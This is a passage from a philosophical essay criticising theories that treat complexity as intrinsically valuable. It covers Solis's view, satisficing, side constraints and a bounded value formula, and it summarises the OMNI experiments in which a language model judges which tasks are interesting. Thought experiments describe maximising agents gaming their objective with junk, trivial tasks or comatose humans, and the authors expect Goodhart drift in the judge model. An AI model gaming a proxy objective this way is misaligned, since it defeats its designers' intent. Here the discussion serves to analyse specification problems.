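A third kind of repair is based on what complex things do. Solis (2022), in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, proposes that people should preserve and enhance "net positive" deep information. He rejects every numerical measure of complexity, including logical depth, and identifies complex systems by a list of features. Such systems have many interacting parts without central control, need a flow of energy, organize themselves and behave in ways their parts alone would not suggest. Living things, ecosystems and stock markets qualify, but symphonies and novels do not, so Solis gives these works only instrumental value, based on what they mean to people.

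Solis argues that complex systems have intrinsic value because without them there would be no moral agents and hence no ethics. This shows that complex systems are necessary for ethics, but something can be necessary without being valuable in itself. The Sun is also necessary, yet he gives it no moral standing because he thinks nothing people do could significantly affect it.

The words "net positive" exclude systems that intentionally or needlessly harm other deep information, and simpler systems that substantially harm more complex ones. Solis gives the examples of smallpox and malaria, which he says cause higher organisms misery that outweighs the diseases' own complexity. He is right to exclude both. But if "harm" means a loss of complexity, pain that does no lasting damage hardly counts. If it includes misery, as his examples suggest, the theory relies on a judgement about welfare that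 its account of information does not supply. He also needs to know which of two systems is more complex, although he has rejected every way of measuring complexity.

Even with both exclusions, an agent could fill the universe with stock markets on which only unconscious computer programs trade. The programs would adapt to one another and harm nobody. Solis would probably reply that this is pointless, but his list of faults does not include pointlessness.

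Another repair counts complexity only when it performs a function. Functions set a standard of success: a heart's function is to pump blood, so a heart that fails to do so is malfunctioning. This repair rules out noise such as random letters, which have no function. But harmful things can also function well. A thumbscrew may work perfectly, and the malaria parasite is very good at reproducing. If value also depends on how few of the possible arrangements would work, an agent could increase it by building combination locks with more digits. Each additional digit makes the working combination ten times rarer, but a lock with a million digits is no more useful than one with twenty.

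### Enough complexity

A defender could keep the measure but stop maximizing it, for example by satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough. The agent would then aim for a certain level of complexity and have no reason to go beyond it.

Setting a threshold for complexity prevents the agent from turning the whole universe into strings, but junk can meet the threshold, just as coin tosses can reach a cap on Kolmogorov complexity. And if the present world already meets the threshold, the theory gives no reason against replacing it with any other world that also does.

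A softer version lets extra complexity count for less and less. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why the Saturation View needs a firm ceiling when a logarithm also flattens, but noted that a logarithm never stops rising, so a large enough number of barely happy lives would again outweigh a utopia. The same holds for complexity. If value rises with the logarithm of C, every tenfold increase in C adds the same amount of value, so only a ceiling can stop enough scrambled strings from outweighing any fixed loss.

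Side constraints are rules that an agent may not break, whatever it would gain. Suppose an agent must maximize logical depth but keep eight billion people alive. At 81 watts each, their bodies use about 650 billion watts, less than two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Even if growing their food took a thousand times as much energy, the agent could obey the rule and still have almost all of that output left for scrambling strings.

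Someone unsure about the value of depth would give up very little of it to protect humanity, which is a good argument for such a rule. But the rule would protect only what it specifies. If it only requires people to be alive, the agent could put everyone in a permanent coma to save space. If it also requires them to be awake, the agent could keep them in cells. Adding health, freedom and friendship would help, but the list would gradually become a description of a good human life. Benthall instead tried to protect humanity with a formula, relative depth, but a stored archive was enough to satisfy it.

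### A language model as judge

AI researchers face a practical version of this problem when they try to build agents that keep learning new skills indefinitely. Choosing tasks on which an agent is improving helps, but an agent can keep improving at trivial tasks forever, for instance by arranging cutlery in slightly different ways. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argue that formulas for what is interesting have consistently failed. They instead use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, because it has learned what people find interesting or boring from a vast amount of human writing.

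Their system first weights each task by how quickly the agent's success rate is changing. It then gives a language model the tasks the agent already does well, and the model predicts which other tasks people would find interesting. The system multiplies the weight of each task predicted to be boring by 0.001.

In Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. One kind of boring task was collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. The table gives the median number of tasks learned across ten runs.

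| How the system chose tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the language model | 82 | 14 |

The agent even learned more of the boring tasks when it practised them less. In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, the language model generated new ones, and the agent learned 13, compared with 2 when the system added random tasks and used learning progress alone. The researchers themselves decided which Crafter tasks were boring, so the Crafter experiment shows that the model's choices matched theirs in fairly clear cases. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a successor, adds a second check, in which another model compares each proposed task with the most similar tasks in an archive and decides whether it is new and worthwhile.

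These systems use human judgement to guide learning and don't treat a score for interestingness as the purpose of the universe. Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to their own judge, a language model. If they trained a task generator to produce tasks the model rates as interesting, those ratings might eventually stop being a good indicator of what is interesting, so they suggest correcting the model with regular human feedback.

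The discount of 0.001 works because OMNI's measure of progress can't grow without limit. The same discount would not stop an agent that earned Schmidhuber's reward for every bit saved. The encryption device yields 8 trillion bits a round, and a thousandth of that is still 8 billion, while a novel contains only about half a million.

### A pattern without a proof

The repairs suggest a dilemma. If a repair uses only formal terms, such as similarity or rarity, an agent can find junk that satisfies them. If it excludes the junk by requiring experiences to be good or systems to be harmless, it relies mainly on a value judgment that doesn't come from complexity.

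The first half of the dilemma is an observed pattern that has no proof. Taken literally, it is false, since a formula can make any chosen world its maximum, but whoever wrote it would already have to know which world was excellent. Nothing rules out that a short formula that nobody had fitted to human values could have a good maximum. But critics have found a bad maximum for one measure after another, usually without much effort, so anyone who proposes a new measure should expect it to have one too until they have looked hard and found none.

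The second half is a problem only for people who want complexity to replace welfare. Utilitarians also need an account of which experiences are good, and nobody thinks this refutes them. Forethought and Livermore both start with welfare and use variety to choose between two equally happy worlds.

### One good among several

A more modest theory can therefore avoid the dilemma by treating complexity as one of several goods and limiting how much it can count. Let W be the value of everything else, measured in good years of human life, and let the value of a world be

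V = W + 100 × *c*/(1 + *c*),

where *c* is the amount of complexity on some agreed scale. Raising *c* from 1 to 2 adds about 17 years, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds less than four days. No amount of complexity can ever make up for losing more than 100 good years of life. An agent following this formula would care about complexity when there was little of it and soon turn to other things.

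The limit of 100 is arbitrary, and somebody has to choose it, just as Heylighen's shopper has to weigh price against safety. People who care a lot about ancient forests or rare languages would want a higher limit. But choosing a limit is less dangerous than choosing a maximand, because a limit that is somewhat too high leads to somewhat too much complexity rather than a universe of strings.

The agent might still put a small share of its resources into junk, because a disk of scrambled strings could be the easiest way to raise *c*. A defender can prevent this by counting complexity only in things that are worth having for another reason, such as a friendship, music that people enjoy, or a forest full of animals whose lives go well, so that the disk would add nothing. Nozick's organic unity could replace complexity in the formula, with the same restriction.
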